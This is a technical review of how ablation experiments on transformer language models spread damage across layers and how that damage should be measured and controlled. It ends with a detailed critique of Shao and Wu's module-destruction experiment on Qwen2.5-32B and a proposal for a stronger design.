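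The location of the damage also seems to matter. The first layer of GPT-2 Small reduces relative errors in the token vectors more than any other layer, but it can't reduce errors that arise in its own MLP. This explanation doesn't cover every model with a fragile first layer, because the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B has a ρ of 9.41 and so enlarges the errors it receives.

### Why the last layers are fragile

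Few or no blocks remain to correct errors in the last layers before the model computes its token scores, so an error ratio below 1 does little or nothing to reduce them. In GPT-2 Medium, relative error also grows most in the last layer, where ρ is about 2.

*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cites the finding by Gromov and colleagues that the last layer is essential for generating text, but notes that it may not be essential for other uses, such as turning texts into vectors for comparison. This suggests that the layer mainly prepares the residual stream for predicting the next token. Shao and Wu found that damage to early or late blocks always reduced replies to nonsense, so they limited their experiment to blocks 5 to 30.

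### Critical neurons and super weights

Some of the fragility comes from a tiny number of components. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked the neurons of 21 models by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons. Most of these critical neurons were in the down_proj matrices of layers near the beginning or end of the model.

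Disabling all of the critical neurons at once does far more damage than disabling only some of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has a perplexity of 17.9, disabling any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity to at most 18.5, any three to at most 24.9, and all four to about 1.6 million. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore not reveal their importance.

Disrupting Qwen2.5-32B required ablating 45 neurons, more than for any other model in the study, and its perplexity then rose from 7.4 to 101. Ablating three neurons was enough to raise the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B to about 22,000. Models in the same family can therefore differ greatly in fragility, and size doesn't explain the difference.

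Even single weights can be critical. Yu and colleagues (2025) called such weights "super weights" and also located them in down_proj. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The critical weights are the ones that produce unusually large activations, and zeroing the weights with the largest values had no effect. The pattern doesn't appear in every model.

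These large activations may explain why so few components matter so much. Sun and colleagues (2024) described "massive activations", which are extremely large values that persist at fixed positions across many layers. The residual stream carries such a value forward until a later block cancels it, so losing it in an early layer changes the input to every layer that would normally receive it. Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not simply outliers in scale, because the collapse also occurs at higher numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the neurons' activations are of ordinary size.

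### Self-repair

Later layers can also make an ablated component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that other layers of a language model partly made up for an ablated one, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced this kind of self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

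Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage self-repair hides. They used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Li and Janson, which the model has to complete with the right name. Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. Gupta and colleagues zeroed the output of the heads that find the name and split the result into:

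```
drop in output = lost contribution − weaker suppression
                 − backup from other parts − effect of normalisation
```

With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair restored 0.97 points of the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's score. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 points, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

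The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 points. In the 410-million-parameter model, self-repair more than made up for the loss, so the heads would have seemed useless. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 points was not recovered. Larger models suppress the predicted name less, so self-repair has less suppression to lift. The OPT family showed a similar trend. If the trend also holds for Qwen2.5-32B, self-repair would hide relatively little of the damage, though these results cover only one narrow skill.

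Despite its name, self-repair may not be a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components involved already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. They asked four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ of these neurons from its normal value of 1, through a neutral 0, to a reversed −1. They found that the contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

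```
contribution = own + γ · λ
```

If γ is negative, the component acts as a counterweight to the main signal. Suppose the signal adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and a counterweight with γ = −2 and no contribution of its own subtracts 2. Removing the signal also removes this subtraction, so the score falls by 8 points instead of 10. The counterweight appears to repair 2 points of the damage, although the rule that determines its output has not changed.

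Of the 81 later components tested, 52 counteracted the main signal, 16 reinforced it and 13 showed no reliable relation to it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the apparent repair. But the study covers only one kind of question with a one-word answer, so it doesn't rule out other mechanisms for other tasks.

Both accounts imply that ablating components one at a time can miss backups, because a backup may look irrelevant while the main component works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main components first, then measures how much more harm each further ablation does than it did in the intact model. The method recovered the known backup heads for the task with the two names and worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Shao and Wu destroyed o_proj in 26 blocks at once, which also disabled any backup heads in those blocks, so only the MLPs and the attention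 heads in other blocks could still compensate.

### What this means for ablating layers

Damage that spreads through later layers can make a layer seem more important than its own computation justifies. Suppose every layer of a 64-layer model had a ρ of 1.1, and an ablation caused the same relative error in layer 5 as in layer 60. By the end of the model, the V of the early error would be 1.1⁵⁵ ≈ 190 times that of the late one. An experimenter who compared only the outputs would conclude that layer 5 matters far more. With a ρ below 1, layer 60 would seem more important instead.

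Basu and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in GPT-2 Small. A layer's own ρ didn't predict how far damaging that layer would change the model's internal vectors, but the product of the ρ values of all later layers predicted it moderately, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.44.

The adapters of Labiosa and colleagues show the same problem, although they were meant to help and destroyed no weights. On clean text, a model with an adapter was identical to the original up to the adapted layers and differed from it in every later layer, even though those later layers were intact. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters in all four models tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter did the most harm at layers 8 to 11, where it lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points.

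Researchers can separate a layer's own contribution from the damage that spreads through later layers by removing the layer's update while holding the outputs of all later parts at their normal values. Gupta and colleagues use this calculation as their baseline. If the model's output barely changes in this test but collapses when the later layers recompute their outputs from the changed input, the layer matters mainly through its effect on them. Mean ablation can then help show whether those layers lack information or fail because the input is unfamiliar.

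Shao and Wu damaged the same blocks for every matrix, so differences in depth can't explain their results. But blocks 31 to 64 still received the damaged blocks' output. When destroying the MLPs in blocks 5 to 30 turns a reply into nonsense, the ability to converse may depend on those MLPs or on later blocks that no longer receive a usable input.

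## How the damage is measured and which controls it needs

The same ablation can look harmless or catastrophic depending on the test. For example, a damaged model may still choose the right answer from a list when it can no longer write that answer. Experimenters can grade replies by hand, measure perplexity, score multiple-choice tests or check freely written answers, and each method misses some kinds of damage.

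### The four output levels

Shao and Wu grade replies on a four-level scale. Three of the examples below are replies to a 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problem about how long a nine-kilometre walk with a coffee stop takes. They come from models that Shao and Wu assembled from parts of two other models. The example for level II is hypothetical.

| Level | Reply | Example |
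|---|---|---|
| I | Random or nonsense tokens | "walking speeds increase speeds faster walking speeds" |
| II | Normal sentences that don't fit the task | A fluent paragraph about growing coffee |
| III | Sentences that fit the task, but reasoning that fails on difficult problems | An attempted solution that ends with the wrong answer, 12 minutes |
| IV | Reasoning that is correct in most cases | A worked solution with the right answer, 204 minutes |

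The scale measures what a user would notice. But it puts fluency, relevance and correct reasoning in a single order, and a model can lose one without losing the others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report that Mistral-7B without layer 24 still solved problems about as well as before, but kept rambling after giving a valid answer. The prompt also limits which levels an experimenter can observe. Levels III and IV differ only on difficult problems, so small talk can't show whether a model still reasons.

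Shao and Wu based their grades for the destroyed modules on a single conversation, although they saw similar patterns in others. They acknowledge that some of their results rest on qualitative judgement rather than statistics. Such results would be more reliable if the graders didn't know which module the experimenter had destroyed.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to the tokens of an existing text:

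```
perplexity = exp( − average of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )
```

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If it gave all 151,643 regular tokens of Qwen2.5 the same probability, its perplexity would be 151,643. A perplexity above that means the model is confidently wrong.

Perplexity can reveal damage too slight to change any reply. However, it measures how well the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from the model's own output, so it doesn't capture how errors build up in a generated reply.

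Perplexity also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains five digits that the model has to calculate, and an ablation lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.01. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only 2.3%, even though the model can no longer do the calculation.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

A typical multiple-choice test doesn't have the model generate text. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the answer. If an ablation reduces the probability of the right option from 0.4 to 0.0004 and that of the best wrong option from 0.2 to 0.0002, the answer is still marked correct, although the model would almost certainly produce something else if it generated text freely.

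Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*. They removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B without retraining it. Its average perplexity on three texts rose from 15.6 to 7,165, while its average accuracy on six tests fell only from 74.1% to 55.4%. Three of these tests have two answer options and the other three usually have four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. The model therefore kept about half of its lead over guessing.

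Two other versions of Qwen3-8B, each without seven layers, had perplexities of 23.1 and 994 but almost the same accuracy, about 61%. Kim and colleagues also compared models from which they had removed layers chosen to keep perplexity low. In five of six comparisons, lower perplexity tended to go with slightly lower accuracy. Each comparison covered only seven models, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat perplexity as a substitute for accuracy.

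### Free generation

Writing an answer is a harder test than multiple choice, because a damaged model has to continue its own text. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four chat models and retrained them on answers written by the intact versions. In the best case, Llama-3.1-8B retained 90% of its original performance on seven multiple-choice tests but only 63% on four generation tests covering maths, programming and summarising.

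Retraining the models specifically for the test did not close the gap. On GSM8K maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.4% intact and 2.1% without seven of its 28 layers. Retraining on GSM8K's training problems raised its score to 65.2%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% without eight of its 32 layers and recovered to 51.5%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% after the same retraining, compared with 46.1% for the intact model. Reinforcement learning brought a version without seven layers to 28.5%, so 11.3% isn't the highest score a pruned Mistral-7B can reach.

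Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers damages basic skills. They gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the most probable next token was the right digit. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three models fell to 29%. The answer is a single token, so errors that build up over a long reply can't explain the drop.

In one reply, a damaged model had to calculate how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It used the right steps but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then also multiplied 364 by 7 incorrectly.

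One wrong bracket can stop a program from running, and removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased errors of this kind. A pass-or-fail test gives such a slip the same score as a complete failure to understand the task, so it helps to sort the errors by type.

When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the models' summaries of news articles stayed largely stable, but their maths and programming scores dropped sharply for certain layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the text remained mostly fluent even when these scores dropped, so fluent replies are poor evidence that the model can still reason.

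### Long reasoning

Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often do better when they can write more. Researchers call this test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B (a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 reasoning examples).

Removing layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its MMLU accuracy gradually, but its accuracy on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 dropped after the first layer was removed and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. The table shows its AIME accuracy at different limits on reasoning length, averaged over three methods of reducing the number of layers.

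| Limit on reasoning | One layer fewer | Two layers fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 2,048 tokens | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 8,192 tokens | 44.8% | 14.8% |

The damaged models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% after they removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, and to 100% after they removed two layers. Retraining almost eliminated the loops, but accuracy remained far below that of the intact model when two or three layers were missing, so measuring repetition alone would overstate the recovery.

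Recovery also depended on which layers the model had lost. After light retraining on 1,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored at most 20.0% without the two layers with the lowest Block Influence, but up to 56.7% without two of its deepest layers. Wang and colleagues chose the training settings using the test problems, so both figures may be too high.

### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when damage is so severe that every condition gets the lowest possible score and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Shao and Wu encountered this when they destroyed modules in more than 26 blocks, because the replies were then often nonsense whichever module they chose. Even in blocks 5 to 30, destroying any of the three MLP matrices gave level I, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most.

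*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied models that combine attention with mechanisms that use less computation to move information between tokens. Of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, six use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Removing the 18 linear layers lowered MMLU accuracy from 48.9% to 25.0%, and removing the six attention layers lowered it to 21.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so the two results are hardly distinguishable.

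Perplexity still differed greatly, rising from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to 268,337 without the linear ones. But it's not clear how much this difference means, since both models had lost all ability to answer the questions.

The score from guessing can also be close to the intact model's score. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could tell if a word in a medical note was jargon. The intact model was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disabling the components that seemed most important did little more harm than disabling random ones. Keng and Sun conclude that the skill is spread over many components. However, the intact model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the test could hardly have shown a large difference between the two.

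### Graded damage

The simplest way to avoid the floor is to do less damage. Borobia and colleagues did this with Falcon-H1-0.5B, whose 36 blocks each contain an attention part and a state-space part, another cheap alternative to attention. Disabling either kind throughout the model reduced MMLU accuracy to about 22%. Disabling it only in the middle 12 blocks revealed a difference:

| Disabled in the middle third | MMLU | GSM8K |
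|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% | 40% |
| State-space parts | 45.4% | 28% |
| Attention parts | 44.1% | 0% |

The two ablations reduced multiple-choice accuracy by similar amounts, but only the loss of attention left the model with no correct maths solutions. The GSM8K scores for the damaged models come from only 50 problems, but a difference between 14 correct answers and none is unlikely to be chance.

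Experimenters can also increase the damage in small steps. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Too Big to Fail* to imitate the language of people with dementia. They disabled a growing share of the attention heads in four sizes of GPT-2, taking half from the most important heads and half from the least important. After each step, they measured perplexity on healthy people's descriptions of a picture used in dementia tests. Larger models needed a disproportionately large share of their heads disabled before they showed similar impairment. Gradual damage reveals such differences, which complete destruction would hide. Li and colleagues compare this result to cognitive reserve, the idea that some brains can sustain more damage before symptoms appear. However, a rise in perplexity alone doesn't show that the model's errors resemble those of patients.

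The same method would suit Shao and Wu's experiment. Instead of deleting an attention update a, one could multiply it by a factor α:

```
x′ = x + α · a
```

At α = 1 the model is intact, and α = 0 is equivalent to zeroing o_proj. Lowering α in steps, separately for attention and the MLPs, would show how much of each update the model can lose before its replies drop to a lower level.

### The text used for scoring

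Which layers look dispensable depends partly on the text used to score them. Kim and colleagues compared two criteria for choosing layers to remove. One kept perplexity low on ordinary web text, and mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the model. The other preserved the model's preference for right answers to commonsense questions, and removed more scattered layers. With the simplest selection method and seven layers removed, Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 25.4 under the first criterion and 7,165 under the second.

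This comparison changed both the text and the measure, so it can't show which of them caused the difference. It also used only one random seed. Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they calculated the same score, Block Influence, on different texts. These were the three layers with the lowest scores, starting with the lowest:

| Text | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 20, 17, 21 | 25, 27, 26 |
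| Competition maths (MATH500) | 2, 3, 1 | 25, 24, 26 |
| AIME problems | 2, 3, 1 | 25, 23, 24 |

Which layers look dispensable can depend on the text used. In Qwen3-8B, switching from books to maths changed all three layers chosen as dispensable, but in Llama-3.1-8B the choice hardly changed. An experimenter should therefore check this for each model.

### Matched random controls

Destroying any large part of a model is likely to do harm, so to show that a particular part matters, an experimenter has to compare the effect of damaging it with that of equal damage to randomly chosen parts. Keng and Sun made this comparison in a second test, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The intact model scored 76.1%, far enough above the 20% expected from guessing for a drop in accuracy to be measurable.

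One study ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs by how well each one's direct contribution to the output predicted the right answer. Disabling the top 20 reduced accuracy to chance, while disabling random components lowered it much more gradually. The random control shows that disabling just any 20 components would not have caused the same drop.

This doesn't show that the top 20 components contain knowledge of medical terms, since they might help the model answer any question that calls for a letter. Keng and Sun therefore also scored components on general yes-or-no questions. Only nine components were in the top 50 for recognising jargon in both medicine and materials science but not in the top 50 for the general questions. Disabling the same components and testing the model on an unrelated task would be a more direct check.

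Random controls can mislead if they include unusually important parts. Borobia and colleagues compared removing the six attention layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing six random layers, repeating the random removal five times. Perplexity averaged 41,154 after the random removals, about 66 times the 625 after removing the attention layers. But one random trial removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged only 350. Without that trial, removing the attention layers appears more damaging than removing random ones.

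The first layer uses linear attention, so removing the attention layers never removes it. A fairer control would choose layers from similar depths. Averaging the logarithm of perplexity would also limit the influence of a single extreme trial, giving at most about 1,250 here instead of 41,154.

### Equal amounts of damage

Matching the number of components isn't enough if they differ in size. In Qwen2.5-32B, destroying o_proj in 26 blocks affects about 680 million weights, while destroying gate_proj in the same blocks affects about 3.7 billion. Destroying gate_proj in five blocks would affect roughly as many weights as destroying o_proj in all 26. If destroying gate_proj in those five blocks also reduced replies to nonsense, the number of weights couldn't explain the difference between the two matrices.

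The number of weights isn't always a good measure of damage either. Zeroing v_proj has exactly the same effect as zeroing o_proj, which has five times as many weights. One could instead match ablations by the size of the error they cause in the residual stream, for example the relative error V after the last damaged block. A difference in replies would then be harder to attribute to the amount of damage.

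### Prompts, seeds and sampling settings

A result from one prompt may depend on its wording. Keng and Sun asked their question about medical jargon in five ways and compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on medical text. Llama-3.1-8B did better with every wording, but its lead varied from 4.2 to 9.3 percentage points. They used only one wording for their ablations, so it's unclear how much those results depend on it.

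Scores also vary between runs when the model samples its tokens. Three experiments by Wang and colleagues appear to include the same condition, Qwen3-8B with two layers removed and a 1,024-token reasoning limit, but its AIME accuracy was 10.7%, 16.7% and 20.0%. A difference of a few points between two ablations on this test is therefore weak evidence that one did more damage.

Sampling settings also affect the measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried to stop loops by penalising repeated tokens. In a model with one layer removed, the strongest penalty lowered AIME accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%. They tested the penalties only on damaged models, so we can't tell from this result whether an intact model would lose as much accuracy. Experimenters should run the intact and damaged models with the same settings.

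Repeating an experiment with different prompts shows how reliable a grade is. If a damaged model gives replies that fit the context for all 20 randomly chosen prompts, an experimenter can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 86% of similar prompts. If the model is tested on only one prompt and succeeds, that lower bound is 5%.

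## The dialogue experiment on Qwen2.5-32B

Shao and Wu call the method they used in their dialogue experiment the Destruction Stethoscope. It is one of four diagnostic tools in their NeurIPS 2025 paper, and the only one used to look for the parts of a model that support conversation rather than reasoning.

### Design

In each run, Shao and Wu destroyed one kind of matrix, for example every q_proj, in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, leaving the other 38 of its 64 blocks intact. They gave the model a prompt and graded its reply on their four-level scale. If the reply still reached level III, a meaningful answer that fits the conversation, they judged that kind of matrix unimportant for conversation.

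They chose the range by trial and error, because damaging earlier or later blocks, or more of them, usually reduced every reply to nonsense. Because they chose a range where the replies differed, the results can show which losses the model tolerates for longer as the damage spreads, but not which matrices it could do without altogether.

The prompt asked for a short paragraph about the importance of reading books. Shao and Wu illustrate level I with two replies, a string of opening brackets and an endless repetition of "the importance of course". The level II reply was "Can you provide me with some data?" The level III reply began "Absolutely! Reading is a crucial skill that can help students improve". This request doesn't test difficult reasoning, so level III was in effect the top grade.

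### Results

| Destroyed in blocks 5 to 30 | Zeroed | Reinitialised |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj | I | I |
| k_proj | I | I |
| v_proj | III | II |
| o_proj | III | III |
| up_proj | I | I |
| gate_proj | I | I |
| down_proj | I | I |

Removing the 26 blocks entirely also gave level I.

Shao and Wu conclude that, for conversation, all three MLP matrices are essential, q_proj and k_proj are important, v_proj plays a minor role and o_proj appears unimportant. They conjecture that o_proj is mainly responsible for reasoning and all the other modules for conversation. This conjecture assigns v_proj to conversation, although the model could still converse when v_proj was set to zero.

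Their main caveat is that the table reflects a single conversation, not statistics from many experiments. They observed similar patterns in other conversations but don't report how many or how they graded them. They describe these observations as "admittedly weaker" and offer the division of labour only as a conjecture. They also warn that their findings come from a few model families and may not generalise.

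The paper also doesn't give a grade for the intact model or the number of random draws behind each reinitialised result. The missing grade matters because "Qwen2.5-32B" is the name of the version without chat training, which may wander off topic even when undamaged. The name could also be shorthand for the chat version, which the paper uses elsewhere.

The software setup can also change the level of a reply. In a separate experiment, Shao and Wu found that merged models often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies through one software interface, but gave coherent ones through another. They suspect that the first interface misread the system prompt.

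### Eleven different experiments

Some of the 15 grades come from models that carry out the same computation. As the algebra of zeroing predicts, the seven zeroing results amount to three observations: level I for averaged attention, level III for no attention and level I for no MLPs.

Checking for agreement within a group tests the code without extra work, though agreement gives no information about the model. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the model should write the same reply, word for word, whether v_proj or o_proj is zeroed. If the replies differ, the code has a mistake.

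Removing whole blocks adds little, since the model already produced nonsense without the MLPs.

Reinitialising gives seven different computations, which brings the total to 11. Eight of the 11 give level I. The other three are the model without attention, the one with random v_proj matrices and the one with random o_proj matrices.

Five of the seven matrices already gave the lowest level when zeroed, so they can't test the claim that reinitialising does more damage than zeroing. Of the other two, v_proj and o_proj, only v_proj gave a lower level when reinitialised, and that one-level drop in one conversation is the table's only evidence for the claim.

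### Why averaged attention is worse than none

According to the table, q_proj and k_proj matter for conversation while o_proj does not. But q_proj and k_proj can affect the residual stream only through o_proj. Once o_proj is zero in blocks 5 to 30, zeroing, randomising or deleting q_proj, k_proj and v_proj in those 26 blocks, nearly a billion weights, would not change a single token of the reply. The model still reached level III with o_proj zeroed, so it can converse about reading books without the queries and keys of those blocks.

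Shao and Wu's rule therefore leads to a contradiction. Zeroing q_proj makes it look important, but zeroing o_proj shows that q_proj is dispensable. Dropping the second half of the rule, that a module must be important if the model fails without it, resolves the contradiction. With q_proj or k_proj zeroed, the model fails because attention keeps running and adds a misleading update. Zeroing o_proj does less harm because it removes the update entirely, but that doesn't make q_proj more important than o_proj.

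The loss of attention sinks probably explains much of the harm. A sink token has a small value vector, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such small values in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites earlier work that describes the sink as a gate for switching off heads with nothing to contribute. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) similarly argues that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much.

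Zeroing q_proj or k_proj leaves the first token's stream vector unchanged at every depth, but it disables the gate because heads in the damaged blocks can no longer attend more to that token than to others. All 1,040 heads in the 26 blocks then contribute, including those that are normally inactive.

Averaging attention doesn't always do this much harm. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) describes a similar change to BERT, made one layer at a time by setting the query and key matrices to zero and replacing the value matrix with one that passes its input through unchanged. The experiment then measured how well the layer's output predicted human brain activity. Predictions from deep layers other than the last got worse, but those from shallow layers improved for contexts of up to 25 words. The two results don't conflict,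 because Shao and Wu averaged attention in 26 layers at once, in a model that has to generate text.

### Why random values may do more harm than a random output matrix

Random o_proj matrices also add a wrong signal, yet the model still reached level III. One possible reason is again the sink. A head that attends to the sink passes almost nothing to o_proj, so its output stays near zero even when o_proj is random, and the gate still works.

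Heads can't use the sink token to stay inactive when v_proj is random. A trained v_proj gives the sink token a small value, but a random one gives it a value about as large as any other token's. Every head that relied on the sink then adds a sizeable random vector to the residual stream. This could explain why the reply fell to level II with a random v_proj but not with a random o_proj.

The direction of the error may also matter. A random o_proj sends its output in arbitrary directions, which seem to disrupt models less than directions that represent a concept. With a random v_proj or averaged attention, the wrong content still passes through the trained o_proj, so it is more likely to land in directions that later blocks use. Both explanations fit the order of the grades, but a single difference between levels II and III could also be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with new random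 matrices would show whether the difference holds.

### What the MLP result shows

The strongest result in the table is that the model could converse without the attention updates in 26 blocks but not without the MLP updates in the same blocks. Each ablation deletes 26 updates from the stream and inserts no new content. Pruning studies have found the same asymmetry on other tests. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), skipping attention in about a third of the layers lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 54.3 to 52.4, while skipping whole layers lowered it to 41.3.

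So the MLPs in blocks 5 to 30 matter for Qwen2.5-32B's ability to converse. The table can't show how many of them matter, or whether the difference between deleting MLP and attention updates is simply due to the MLPs' size. Deleting the MLP updates puts about 11 billion weights out of use, compared with about 1.6 billion for the attention updates. The MLPs of just four blocks hold as many weights as the attention parts of all 26.

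Much of the damage may even come from one or two MLPs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations of the first token to one or two early blocks in each model they studied. The MLPs in those blocks produce the extreme values, and attention sinks form on the tokens that have them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the source is the MLP of the fifth layer.

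*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed one MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, which eliminated attention sinks throughout the model. In Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and ablating a single stage had only a partial effect on a related measure.

If Qwen2.5-32B works like Llama 3 8B, zeroing the MLPs of blocks 5 to 30 could also remove the sinks from blocks 31 to 64. The heads in those later blocks would then be unable to switch off, even though the ablation did not change them directly. The model might therefore fail partly because its attention is disrupted, much as it does when q_proj is zeroed.

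Whether this happened depends on exactly where the range starts. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that massive activations emerge in layer 5 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and Wong and colleagues report that the first-token sink of Qwen2.5-32B appears at layer 5. But the two papers seem to number layers differently, since for Qwen3-8B the first gives layer 7 and the second gives layer 6. Shao and Wu don't state whether they count from zero or one. So the decisive MLP could be one of the first two they destroyed or the last one they left intact.

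Damaging the sink token alone can severely impair a model. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest entries of this token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a test of science questions fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. But Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with designs that suppress massive activations, and these predicted text about as well as models with the standard design, so the trained Qwen models depend on a feature that a differently designed model could do without.

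### Attention in the other 38 blocks

Shao and Wu destroyed o_proj in blocks 5 to 30, but attention still worked in the few blocks before that range and the 30 or more after it, so information about the prompt could still reach the end of the text. The level III reply therefore shows that the model can converse without attention in these 26 blocks, but doesn't show that it can converse with no attention at all.

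The model could not hold a conversation with o_proj zeroed in all 64 blocks. No information would pass between tokens, so the model would have to predict each next token from the current one alone, and its reply could not reflect the user's question about books. Conversation therefore requires o_proj in at least some blocks, and the same is true of v_proj. Shao and Wu's observation that destroying modules in early or late blocks always gave nonsense supports this, although they don't break it down by matrix.

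A different set of 26 blocks might have given level I for o_proj as well. *GatePrune* (2025) removed attention from growing numbers of layers in two versions of LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers. With carefully chosen layers, perplexity stayed low up to about 16 layers (40%), then rose sharply. With randomly chosen layers, it reached hundreds or thousands, compared with about 5 for the intact first version. Shao and Wu removed attention from 41% of the layers, right at this limit.

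### A stronger version of the experiment

A better experiment would base its changes on the distinct computations instead of the seven matrix names. It would apply each of the following changes to the same blocks and use the intact model's answers to the same prompts as a baseline.

| Change in the chosen blocks | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| Attention off | Whether the model needs these attention updates at all |
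| Plain average over all tokens | How much harm unselective attention does compared with none |
| Each token attends only to itself | Whether mixing tokens causes that harm |
| Each head uses its own average pattern | Whether losing the sink causes that harm |
| MLPs off | Whether the model needs these MLP updates at all |
| MLPs off, except where massive activations arise | Whether one or two MLPs explain most of the effect |
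| MLPs off, attention weights copied from the intact model | Whether the MLPs matter mainly by keeping attention normal |

For the fourth row, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, offer a practical method. They average a head's attention weights over many texts and use this fixed pattern for every new text. The head still prefers the sink or nearby tokens if it did so before, but it no longer responds to what the tokens mean. They store the pattern in compact form:

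```
weight of token j for token i  ∝  exp( α(j) + ρ(i − j) )
```

α describes how much attention each position receives, and ρ describes how attention depends on distance. For a text of 1,000 tokens, together they take 2,000 numbers per head instead of about 500,000.

Replacing a quarter of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model halfway through training raised its final perplexity by only 0.77%. That model could adapt during the rest of its training, so the result doesn't predict how Qwen2.5-32B would perform without retraining. If Qwen2.5-32B could hold a conversation with average patterns but not with plain averages, the loss of the attention sink and other positional patterns probably caused the nonsense.

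The last row uses pattern-preserving ablation, which *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes for attention heads. The model processes the text twice, first undamaged to record all attention weights, then damaged but using the recorded weights. Testing the MLPs this way would require both runs for every new token of the reply. If the recorded weights restored a sensible reply, the MLPs' main contribution would be to keep attention on the right tokens.

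The experiment should test several sets of 26 blocks, including the original range, a run of the same length that begins a few blocks later, safely after the massive activations arise, a scattered set and several random ones. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) derives upper bounds suggesting that replacing attention in an earlier layer can cause larger differences, because they pass through more layers. Testing the same number of blocks at different depths would separate the effect of depth from that of the number of blocks. Shorter runs of 4, 8 and 16 blocks would show at what length each kind of damage first lowers the level.

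With 100 prompts per condition, the margin of error for the share of level III replies is at most about 10 percentage points. The prompts should include arithmetic as well as small talk. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that models without attention in their upper layers could often still handle questions about capitals, reading comprehension and news summaries, but their performance on maths exercises fell to chance. A request for a paragraph about reading would not have revealed this loss.

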